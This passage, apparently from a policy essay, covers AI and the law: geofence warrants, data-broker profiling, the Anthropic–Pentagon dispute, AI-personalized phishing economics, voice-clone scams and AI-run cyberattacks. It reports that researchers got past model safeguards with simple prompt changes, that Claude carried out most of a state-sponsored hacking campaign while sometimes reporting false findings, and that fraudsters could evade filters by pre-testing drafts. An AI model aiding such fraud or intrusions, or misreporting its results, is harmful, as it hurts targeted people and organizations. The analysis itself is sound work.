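*Chatrie* answered that question on 29 June 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000 in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They got a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been inside a geofence, an area extending 150 metres from the building, around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The police chose nine of them and got two hours of their location data, including places outside the geofence. They then got the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

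The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres. Carpenter's phone company had recorded his position about 101 times a day and placed him within an area of one-eighth to four square miles.

The justices held, six to three, that the police had conducted a search. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as one. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the police had picked those hours from a complete record. She also rejected a time limit because it would be hard to apply. If obtaining six hours of data did not count as a search, for example, it would be unclear whether an officer could request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. The amount of phone location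 data the police obtain therefore no longer determines whether they have conducted a search.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. He thought the records were Chatrie's own property, and he asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should be a search when an officer could tail a man for the same time without a warrant. One possible answer is that, by Bankston and Soltani's figures, two hours of tailing by a five-car team would cost $550 per suspect, so the police would need a strong interest in him to do it. They also could not go back after a robbery and follow 19 strangers, however much they spent.

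In *Jones*, Alito had treated four weeks of tracking very differently from tracking a short trip. Here he dissented, and said the majority had removed the limits that made *Carpenter* tolerable. He thought it had moved the problem of where to draw the line without solving it. Bank records can show which clinics, churches and bars a person visits, yet the police can still get them without a warrant. He asked whether the police could also get someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches without one.

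The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Chatrie may stay in prison even if it was invalid, because courts can admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a defective warrant.

Alito also called the procedure obsolete. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such requests. The ruling will probably outlast the procedure, since it also covers phone location records held by other companies. But the history of geofences gives reason to doubt that warrants alone keep the number of requests down. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, all approved by a judge. They stopped at Google because the company changed where it kept the data, which is the sort of restraint by design that Lessig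 described.

A legislature could also limit the number of searches directly. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose capping how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. The cap would not name any technology, and it would make officers save their searches for cases that matter, much as the cost of a five-car team once did. But the right level would be difficult to set. A generous cap would not restrain the police, and a force that reached a strict one by November might have to let a serious crime go uninvestigated.

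### Profiles from data on sale

In both phone cases, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government ordered a company to hand over records. Agencies can instead buy data from brokers, who collect it from apps and websites, or they can gather it in public places. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, the company Flock Safety uses number-plate cameras to scan 20 billion vehicles a month, puts the results in a nationwide database that police can search, and uses AI to alert officers within seconds. The United States has somewhat under 300 million registered vehicles, so each is scanned about 70 times a month on average.

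Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of acquiring a person's location, not of reviewing it. Review is a small part of the work of tracking one suspect, but it may be nearly all the work of tracking a whole population, because the data is already for sale and someone still has to interpret it. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours, at $50 an hour, to combine one person's movements, purchases and web browsing into a profile. Profiling 260 million adults would then cost $130 billion. If an AI model could do the same work for 50 cents a person, the total would be $130 million, which a large agency could afford.

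These prices are invented. Older software already did part of the work, and advertisers have combined personal data for years without language models. AI adds the ability to read messy material, such as posts, photographs and free-text records, and to answer questions about any person in it. The added risk from AI therefore depends on how much of the remaining work needed human readers, which nobody seems to have measured.

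Combined records can reveal more than any one of them alone. A weekly stop near a hospital, a change in grocery shopping and a few web searches may each mean nothing, but together they may show that someone is ill. A rule that applies to each purchase of data separately will not address this. A model can also make mistakes, such as merging two people with the same name, and it could repeat across thousands of profiles an error that an analyst would make once.

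### Anthropic and the Pentagon

This kind of analysis was one of two issues in a dispute between the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

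In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. If such surveillance is legal, he argued, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Surden's theory supports the claim that the law lags behind AI, but it does not show that a supplier should be the one to fill the gap. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), made the surveillance argument to a federal appeals court, describing how widely the Pentagon and other agencies collect data and the dangers of applying AI to it.

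The Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, said that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, objected to a company holding "a private veto over lawful operations".

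Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance. If every form of it were already illegal, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it, and Anthropic's restriction would add little except a second reason to refuse. The restriction matters most for lawful analysis that Anthropic would still count as mass surveillance, such as profiling people from purchased data. The objection about accountability is serious in those cases, because voters can remove a president but not a supplier. It would be stronger if Congress had considered such profiling and chosen to allow it.

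The restriction was also a weak safeguard. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. A clause in one company's contract can't close a gap in the law if the customer can use another company's model on the same data.

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

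The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied one of the statutes. The court noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

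In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute during the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority said that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

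Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither outcome will change the government's power to buy Americans' data and analyse it with AI.

### Laws on purchases and laws on faces

Alito argued in *Chatrie* that legislatures should take the lead on new methods of investigation. The main American proposals on purchased data don't name AI. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court's approval to get. The Senate never voted on it. Montana passed a law in 2025 that restricts its own agencies in a similar way.

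Such rules work by restricting the purchase of data. An agency that can't buy the data can't give it to a model, and lawmakers don't have to define a model or predict what the next one will do. But these rules do little about data that an agency already holds or that people post publicly. Limits on the use of that data would have to apply to the analysis itself, such as a requirement that an agency get a warrant before compiling a profile of a named person by any means.

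Lawmakers have been more willing to name the technology when it recognizes faces. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would limit the use of facial recognition at American airport checkpoints. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras.

The act also forbids the police to use real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. It sets looser conditions for identifying people later from recordings. The American cases suggest that this distinction is risky, because the justices in *Carpenter* worried most that the police could pick anyone and trace their past movements. A police force that records a protest and runs the faces through a database the next morning can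 learn almost as much as one that identifies people during the protest.

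## Personalized phishing and cloned voices

Fraudsters can use the same scattered personal data that government agencies buy from brokers. In phishing, a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy in a message to get the recipient to click a link, reveal a password or send money. In spear phishing, the fraudster researches the target first and tailors the message. Tailoring used to take a skilled person about half an hour per email, a practical barrier that protected most people. People were also protected on the phone, because hardly any criminal could imitate the voice of a particular stranger's daughter.

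### Why scammers tell unlikely stories

Labour limits even the crudest scams. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why fraudsters who promise a share of a hidden fortune so often claim to be from a country known for that scam. In one collection of these scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

He argues that the first email costs almost nothing to send, but somebody has to carry on a long correspondence with everyone who replies. If a recipient grows suspicious and drops out after twenty emails, the fraudster has wasted all that work. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would drop out later, so the few who reply are the most likely to pay.

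Suppose that a share d of people would pay in the end, that each of them yields a gain G, and that each failed conversation costs C. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C).

Suppose a fraudster gains $1,980 from each person who pays and loses $20 on each person who doesn't. To make a profit, the fraudster needs more than one person in 100 to pay. If a chatbot cuts the $20 loss to 20 cents, about one in 10,000 is enough. The fraudster then no longer needs an absurd story to screen out people who won't pay, and can tell a plausible one.

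Fraudsters usually do better by picking their targets, and they pick more people when conversation gets cheaper. In one of Herley's examples, 1% of people would pay, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs, and a fraudster shown one payer and one non-payer can pick out the payer nine times in ten. The fraudster's most profitable strategy is to pursue 34% of the people who would pay and 1.3% of everyone else. If a failure cost one eleventh as much, those shares would rise to 82% and 18% under Herley's formula. In a city of a million people, the number of victims would rise from 3,400 to about 8,200, and the number of other people drawn into conversation would rise from about 13,000 to 180,000.

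This prediction comes from a simple model that assumes the chatbot persuades people as well as a person would. Talking to victims is also only part of a scammer's work. Herley points out that a thief with stolen banking passwords still has to recruit and manage "mules", who pass the money on through their own accounts.

Some fraudsters do seem to be automating their conversations with victims. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarizes complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, investment fraudsters often use AI to generate thousands of conversations, each different. But criminal groups in Southeast Asia run much of this fraud and force trafficked people to talk to the victims. These groups already spent little on labor, so AI may change less for them than for a fraudster who has to pay wages.

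Herley also proposed defending against fraudsters by flooding them with decoys who reply but never pay. This defence depends on wasting the fraudster's valuable time, but he loses almost nothing if his chatbot spends a week talking to a decoy.

### Two experiments with tailored emails

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could both research the targets and write the emails. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Their program ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. It searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email containing a link.

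Of the people who got an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by the AI program alone, and 56% when a person checked and corrected the program's work. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers spent 34 minutes per target doing the same work by hand for four targets, while the program cost about four cents per email.

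Each group had only about 25 people, so the tie between AI and the experts is approximate. A mistake may also have helped the experts. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link covered all the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). That difference could be chance, but it may also mean that the AI's emails were more effective than the experts'.

A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues emailed 7,700 participants. They used each person's email address to search the web and had a model write a message from what they found, for about $0.03 per email. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing.

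The result was the same whether a person or a model had written the generic emails used for comparison. This suggests that the extra clicks come mostly from the personal details rather than from fluent machine prose. A fraudster who has a chatbot write one generic email saves some work but probably doesn't fool many more people.

### The profit on one email

A click is worth nothing to a fraudster until it leads to money. Heiding and colleagues estimate the revenue from one email by multiplying the chance of a click, the chance that a click leads to a payoff, and the average payoff. For the AI program this gives

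0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.72.

It gives $1.73 for a human expert, so the AI's email is no more lucrative, only faster to produce. The researchers allow 30 minutes for an expert's email and one minute for the AI's.

In an hour, the expert sends two emails and makes about $3.44 after the small cost of sending them, which is about $31 less than the $34.55 he could have earned at the average American wage. The fraudster with AI sends 60 emails in that time and makes about $100 after paying five cents for each, which is $66 more than the average wage.

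| Method | Clicks | Revenue per email | Minutes per email | Hourly profit, US wage | Hourly profit, world average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 11.5% | $0.37 | 15 | −$33 | −$0.80 |
| Human expert | 54.2% | $1.73 | 30 | −$31 | $1.20 |
| AI checked by a person | 56.0% | $1.79 | 4.4 | $7 | $40 |
| AI alone | 53.8% | $1.72 | 1 | $66 | $98 |

The last column is for a fraudster who could otherwise earn $2.25 an hour. Checking the AI's work improves the emails slightly, but not enough to justify the extra time.

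Several of these inputs are weak. The $136 is an industry estimate. Nobody has good data on how often a click leads to a payoff, so the researchers used the rate at which visitors to commercial websites become customers, which has a median of 2.35%. At the lowest rate in their source, 0.6% for real estate, the American with AI loses $11 an hour. At the highest, 7.9% for food and drink, he makes $310 an hour. The researchers also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which by Herley's account can be most of the work.

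The comparison is unfair to the expert as well. The researchers actually wrote one email for the whole expert group, about a research project that would appeal to almost any academic. If they had spread the half hour over 25 recipients, the expert would have made about $52 an hour, not much less than the AI. But a shared email works only when the recipients have a lot in common, so AI's advantage is largest with a mixed group, such as all the customers of a bank.

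A fraudster also has to build the program, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000. At the world average wage and the middle conversion rate, he would recover that after about 9,900 emails. This upfront cost favours large operations, unless somebody sells the finished program to small ones.

### What a good filter would do to the profit

The same researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious 381 emails looked. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. If every inbox had a filter that good, only 2.75% of the fraudster's emails would arrive, and his revenue per email sent would fall from $1.72 to about $0.05. Each email costs him $0.05 to send, so he would lose money once he counted his own time.

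A filter like this works without anybody finding or arresting the fraudster. But at the highest conversion rate, the filtered emails would still bring in 16 cents each, three times the cost of sending. Larger payoffs can also keep fraud profitable despite the filter. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, and losses reported to the FBI in 2025 averaged about $123,000 per complaint. With that much to gain, he can profit even if filters block nearly all his emails.

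The 97.25% is also an average. Claude caught all the AI-written emails but only 81% of the ordinary phishing, which the researchers had expected to be easier to catch. Detection also depended heavily on the model, since GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails addressed to real people.

The test included 18 legitimate emails, far too few to establish how often the filter would block real ones. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of all email is phishing. At that rate, 10,000 emails would include about 100 phishing emails and 9,900 legitimate ones. A filter that caught 97 of the phishing emails but wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate ones would also block 99 real messages, and many people would turn it off.

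Fraudsters would adapt too, for example by running each draft past the same model and sending only the ones that passed. Tailored emails also lack the repeated text that helps identify bulk spam. In the experiment, the participants' ordinary filters blocked none of the AI-written emails, although the researchers had first built up a harmless sending history for their web domains.

Screening emails for phishing is cheap. Heiding and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 emails with a 2025 model costs between $3 and $9. On their most cautious assumption about payoffs, the cheapest of three models is worth using if at least 0.69% of emails are phishing, and the current estimate is above that. The other two models would need 1.12% and 2.56%. The filter becomes better value as the share of phishing rises, because checking an email costs the same whether or not it is fraudulent.

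### A daughter's voice on the phone

Email filters don't screen phone calls. In July 2026 Deborah Del Mastro told a Senate committee about a caller who claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. She was certain that the voice she heard was her daughter's. She sent the callers $5,400 over five and a half hours before learning that her daughter had been safe all along (IANS, *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens*, 2026).

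Scammers have long phoned people and pretended to be a grandchild in trouble, relying on panic and a poor connection. Voice cloning lets them sound like the victim's own grandchild, but it doesn't remove the work of holding the conversation. If people kept Del Mastro on the phone all that time, they earned under $1,000 an hour between them, could work on only one victim at a time, and might have got nothing. An AI agent that could hold such a conversation would let scammers call many families at once.

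Victims told the FBI they lost just over $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025. That is a tiny part of all reported fraud losses, but it doesn't measure the terror of the calls or include losses that victims were too ashamed to report. Under the FCC's ruling on AI voices, calls that use a cloned voice require the recipient's prior consent, but demanding a ransom for an imaginary kidnapping was already a serious crime. The FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word, which is free and works equally well against a human mimic.

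### How much recorded fraud involves AI

The FBI's complaint center received about a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. It labelled 22,364 of them (about 2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It misses victims who never suspected that a machine wrote the messages. It can also include someone who put money into a fake AI trading program, even if a person wrote the whole sales pitch. Such cases could inflate the total considerably, since investment fraud made up $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI argues that many victims must not realize how far AI was involved, because total investment fraud losses exceeded $8 billion. Some surely don't, but the rest of that money could equally have gone to fraudsters who didn't use AI.

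Others often repeat the number without the caveat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* describes the $893 million as losses to "AI-enabled fraud". According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the AI estimate appears to be the FBI's count scaled up, with the same faults. Estimates of total losses differ even more. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

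The trend is also inconclusive. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, when hardly any fraudster had access to a good chatbot. Losses then took three years to double again. Complaints about phishing fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, but phishing itself may not have declined, because the FBI files each complaint under a single type of crime and may count an email that leads to a fake investment as investment fraud.

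Complaints that the FBI filed under phishing and also labelled as AI-related came to $10.3 million. In Heiding and colleagues' model, a fraudster could make that much by sending six million emails, at a cost of about $300,000. So perhaps few fraudsters use the method yet, or the model overestimates what they can make, or most victims don't know that AI was involved. The experiments are good evidence that AI can make tailored fraud much cheaper. But the test of marginal risk requires a measure of how much extra fraud this has caused, and nobody has measured that.

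### Heavier penalties for using AI

Supporters of the AI Fraud Deterrence Act argue that AI makes fraud easier to commit. Representative Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, said that AI "has lowered the barrier of entry for scammers", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud*. An earlier version, introduced in Congress in November 2024, lapsed. The present bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in November 2025. It would double the maximum fine for defrauding a bank from $1 million to $2 million if the offender knowingly used AI, according to Lieu's office.

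American law already allows up to 20 years in prison for mail and wire fraud and up to 30 for bank fraud, so the bill's maximum terms of 20 to 30 years would add little. Courts can also fine a fraudster up to twice what he gained or his victims lost, so a $5 million fraud can already bring a $10 million fine, far more than the bill's maximum fine.

Even a large increase in penalties would deter only people who expect to face a court. In 2025 the FBI received more than 80,000 complaints about fake technical support and fake officials, the two main kinds of call-center fraud. Its joint operations with the Indian police that year led to about 175 arrests, roughly one for every 460 complaints. Not all of these calls came from India, and one arrest can end many frauds. In December 2025, for example, Indian police arrested six people from a network that had deceived more than 600 Americans. But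 under Becker's formula, the expected penalty stays very small even if the penalty doubles, because hardly anyone receives it. Herley's model and the one by Heiding and colleagues both leave out punishment, and Herley explains that he treated the risk of arrest as negligible.

Police can catch some fraudsters. In November 2025 the FBI announced the arrests of nineteen people accused of defrauding more than 500 older Americans of over $40 million. Long prison sentences can keep convicted fraudsters from starting again, and the threat of one may persuade a junior member of a group to testify. Judges can impose those sentences under existing law.

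AI use is also a poor basis for a heavier penalty, because it is hard to prove from the text of an email. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, models were worse at detecting whether AI had written an email than at detecting whether it was suspicious, and emails from newer models were harder to identify. A prosecutor would probably need the offender's computer or account records. If personal details cause most of the harm, as Czybik and colleagues' results suggest, it would make more sense to lengthen a sentence because the offender researched thousands of people to deceive them, whatever tool he used.

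The bill would create a separate offence of using AI to impersonate a federal official. Posing as a federal officer to get money is already a crime. Complaints to the FBI about people impersonating the government nearly doubled in 2025, to 32,424, but only 260 of them mentioned AI.

### A general rule against impersonation

The Federal Trade Commission has a rule against impersonation that doesn't mention AI. Since April 2024 the rule has forbidden anyone to pose as a government agency or a business, whether by letter, email, phone or video. It lets the commission ask a federal court for civil penalties and for money to repay victims. That was a gain, because in 2021 the Supreme Court had taken away the commission's usual way of getting refunds. But like a criminal penalty, the rule does little against a gang the commission can't find.

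In 2024 the commission also proposed two extensions to the rule. The first would forbid impersonating individuals, which would cover the call to Del Mastro. The second would make companies liable for supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for unlawful impersonation. This could apply to a voice-cloning service as well as a seller of false caller IDs. A technology-neutral rule can therefore put pressure on AI developers, and suppliers are much easier to find than their criminal customers.

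The phrase "reason to know" is a weakness because a company that clones voices for audiobooks may have no idea which of its thousands of customers is a kidnapper's accomplice. Lawmakers could give the company a clearer duty, such as checking that the person whose voice it copies has agreed. Such a rule would have to name voice cloning, and this is probably the best argument for naming AI in this area. It would burden honest users only slightly, since most have permission or are copying their own voice. Criminals could still run free software themselves, so the rule's value would depend on how many use commercial services, which nobody seems to have counted.

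A similar duty would work less well for models that write text. Heiding and colleagues got around the models' safeguards by making simple changes to the instructions they gave, and the models never refused to research a target. Better safeguards might now block an obvious request for a phishing email. But a request to summarize online information about a named person looks the same whether it comes from a fraudster or a recruiter.

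### Making banks pay

Britain targeted ordinary bank transfers, which nearly all of its fraudsters had to use. In October 2024 its Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse customers whom fraudsters had tricked into sending money this way, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

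The duty depends on the payment, so a victim doesn't have to show whether a person or a program wrote the message. The duty also gives the sending bank a reason to question an odd transfer, and the receiving bank a reason to close money mules' accounts. Critics worried that customers would become careless and that small payment companies could not afford the claims. The cap and the exception for gross negligence limit both problems. Banks may also delay more of their customers' legitimate payments.

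Banks and email filters can reduce fraud together. Suppose a filter stops 90% of phishing emails, and banks then stop three-quarters of the payments that the remaining emails would have produced. The fraudster keeps only 2.5% of the original revenue, slightly less than with the 97.25% filter alone. Neither defence has to be nearly perfect if the fraudster can't easily avoid either.

Fraudsters can sometimes get around payment rules. The British rule doesn't cover transfers abroad or payments in cryptocurrency, and more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. A fraudster who only wants a password to break into an employer's network doesn't need a payment from the victim.

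American banks can often recover money if they hear about a fraud quickly. The FBI asked banks to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 cases in 2025, and they froze $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58%. These cases are a small fraction of all complaints, and the money in them was probably easier to recover than in most. Freezing an account can also protect later victims. In one of these cases, the FBI had a bank freeze an account in March that had received $1.3 million from an older person in Missouri who was buying a property. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account in a separate fraud. The receiving bank recognized the account and warned the sender's bank, which recalled the money.

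The American Bankers Association wants other industries to share the burden. According to IANS, its vice-president Paul Benda told the Senate committee that AI was "industrialising" traditional scams and that the best prevention was to keep criminals from reaching the victim. Banks have an interest in saying so, since somebody else would then pay. But a bank usually sees only the last step of a fraud that began on a social network or by text message.

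Senator Katie Britt took up this argument in a bill she introduced in November 2026. It would create a White House office to coordinate agencies, banks, phone companies and technology companies (Schoeff, 2026, *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud*). The office would also standardize the names agencies use for different scams, which might at least make future loss figures easier to compare. To address the shortage of investigators, another of Britt's bills would let local police spend federal grants on investigating financial fraud. The House passed its own version in September.

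In June the House voted 414 to 2 for a bill that would let mutual funds postpone a sale if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting an elderly or disabled customer. As Schoeff describes them, none of these bills depends on the use of AI. In November it was unclear whether the Senate would act on them before the end of the year.

A delay may not be enough to protect someone whom a fraudster has courted for months. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of ongoing cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being defrauded. The bureau estimates that its warnings saved them about $226 million, so a fund that postpones a sale should probably use the time to tell the customer why.

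## Cyberattacks run with AI agents

An attacker who phishes an employee's password can use it to enter her employer's computers. In the 1970s, American prosecutors often struggled to say which crime this kind of unauthorized entry was. Theft generally meant taking property away from its owner, but a person who copies a file leaves the original in place. Trespass and burglary meant entering land or a building, but an intruder could now enter a computer from home over a telephone line.

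In 1977 Virginia's highest court overturned the larceny conviction of Charles Lund, a graduate student who had used his university's computer without permission, because larceny required carrying something away and computer time cannot be carried away. In 1988 Britain's highest court cleared two men who had got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox, because the forgery law they were charged under did not cover their actions. Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

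### How a hacking law came to cover office email

The US Congress passed its first computer crime law in 1984 and expanded it in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A House report, which Dickinson quotes, describes the target as "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files". The act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization or exceed their "authorized access". At first it mainly protected computers used by the government and banks. In 1996 Congress extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, which came to include nearly every computer on the internet.

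Companies could also sue under the act, and some used it against disloyal employees. Courts disagreed for years about whether breaking an employer's computer policy counted as exceeding authorized access. If it did, an employee who checked her personal email at work might have committed a federal crime.

The Supreme Court settled most of the question of what counts as exceeding authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, searched a licence plate database for money, against his department's policy. The Court held, six to three, that he had not violated the act. A person exceeds authorized access by getting information that is off limits to them, and Van Buren was entitled to use the database, even for a bad reason. The majority feared that the government's reading would make it a crime to embellish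 an online dating profile. The dissenters objected that Congress in the 1980s could not have had such uses of computers in mind.

Dickinson, who would generally apply existing law to new technology, sees the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a warning. Congress aimed it at a small group of skilled intruders, but its wording later covered ordinary office workers because everyone had started using computers. The Supreme Court took 35 years to narrow it.

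But the old law had gaps that courts could not easily have filled. A judge can extend negligence to cover a new kind of accident, but American judges do not generally create new crimes, because people are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids, so a statute was needed. The statute's vague wording about authorization caused most of the trouble. Some scholars had long argued that it should cover only people who get around a password or another technical barrier. Wording it that way would have spared the office workers while still covering hackers.

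The act names computers but not the tools an intruder uses. A person who tells an AI system to break into a company's network is as guilty as one who types every command, so prosecutors don't need a new offence for AI-run attacks that somebody ordered.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a model that can use software and work through a long task with little supervision. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the campaign as a shift from AI that helps hackers to AI that carries out the attack itself. The attackers still had to check Claude's work,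 because it sometimes reported false findings.

The following August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Defenders then reported such attacks more often. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using tools designed for testing a company's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found the attackers' AI agents faster and more thorough than people, and cheap to run in large numbers. It also found them noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future versions may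 be quieter. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

The NCSC said a tool called Artex is currently getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it in October to break into the European Commission's systems, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups are using it, according to Martin.

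Another incident that month is harder to connect to AI. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals in late October because hackers appeared to have stolen billions of dollars. But hackers were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before they had capable AI, so Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers the industry a poor guide to whether newly found software flaws are doing new harm to society.

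Some people had expected much worse. In the same essay, Lambert revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that little had visibly changed more than a month after a very capable open model came out. He had concluded that even the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest hacking model that spring, would have sped up attacks without making them a different kind of danger. By 30 October, after a wave of disclosures about critical software flaws, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. The NCSC's findings fit his view, since the attackers were doing familiar things more often.

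Acceleration can still do a lot of harm. The NCSC's statement about good practice describes what a well-run organization could have stopped, but many organizations are not well run. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said in its summary that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organizations.

### Who pays for insecure software

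Many organizations run insecure software because the company that could most cheaply fix a flaw usually doesn't pay for the damage. Suppose a software maker could find and remove a flaw before release for $200,000, and the flaw would otherwise cost its customers $5 million. Customers can't easily tell secure software from insecure, and the licence they accept usually disclaims liability, so the maker might lose only $50,000 in future sales and make more money by leaving the flaw in. Economists call the customers' loss an externality, like the harm from a factory's pollution.

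Buyers contribute to the problem too. The British agency blames "tech on the cheap" for weaknesses that AI can now uncover (NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026)). A company that saves money by using old servers may bear only part of the loss when someone steals its customers' data.

An intruder may need only one vulnerable machine, so defenders also have to protect them all. Suppose a company fails to update ten of its 1,000 computers. A human intruder who has time to try twenty at random has about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten. An agent that tries all 1,000 will find every one of them. If the company overlooks only one computer, the human's chance falls to 2%, but the agent still gets in. To withstand an attacker that tries every computer, the company needs a second defence, such as preventing one compromised computer from reaching the others.

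Partly neglected security was often tolerable because attackers had limited time. The half hour of research needed to target each person once protected most people from spear phishing in the same way.

AI also helps defenders find flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes the browser's developers, who fixed 271 flaws in one release after trying an early version of Mythos Preview. An older Claude model had led to 22 fixes two releases earlier. Attackers can no longer use the fixed flaws against people who install the update.

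AI has sped up the first step of a defender's work, finding flaws, more than the later ones. Anthropic says that in the earlier Firefox project, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the program while people were still checking and submitting its first finding. The project sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Developers have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything, and then users have to install it.

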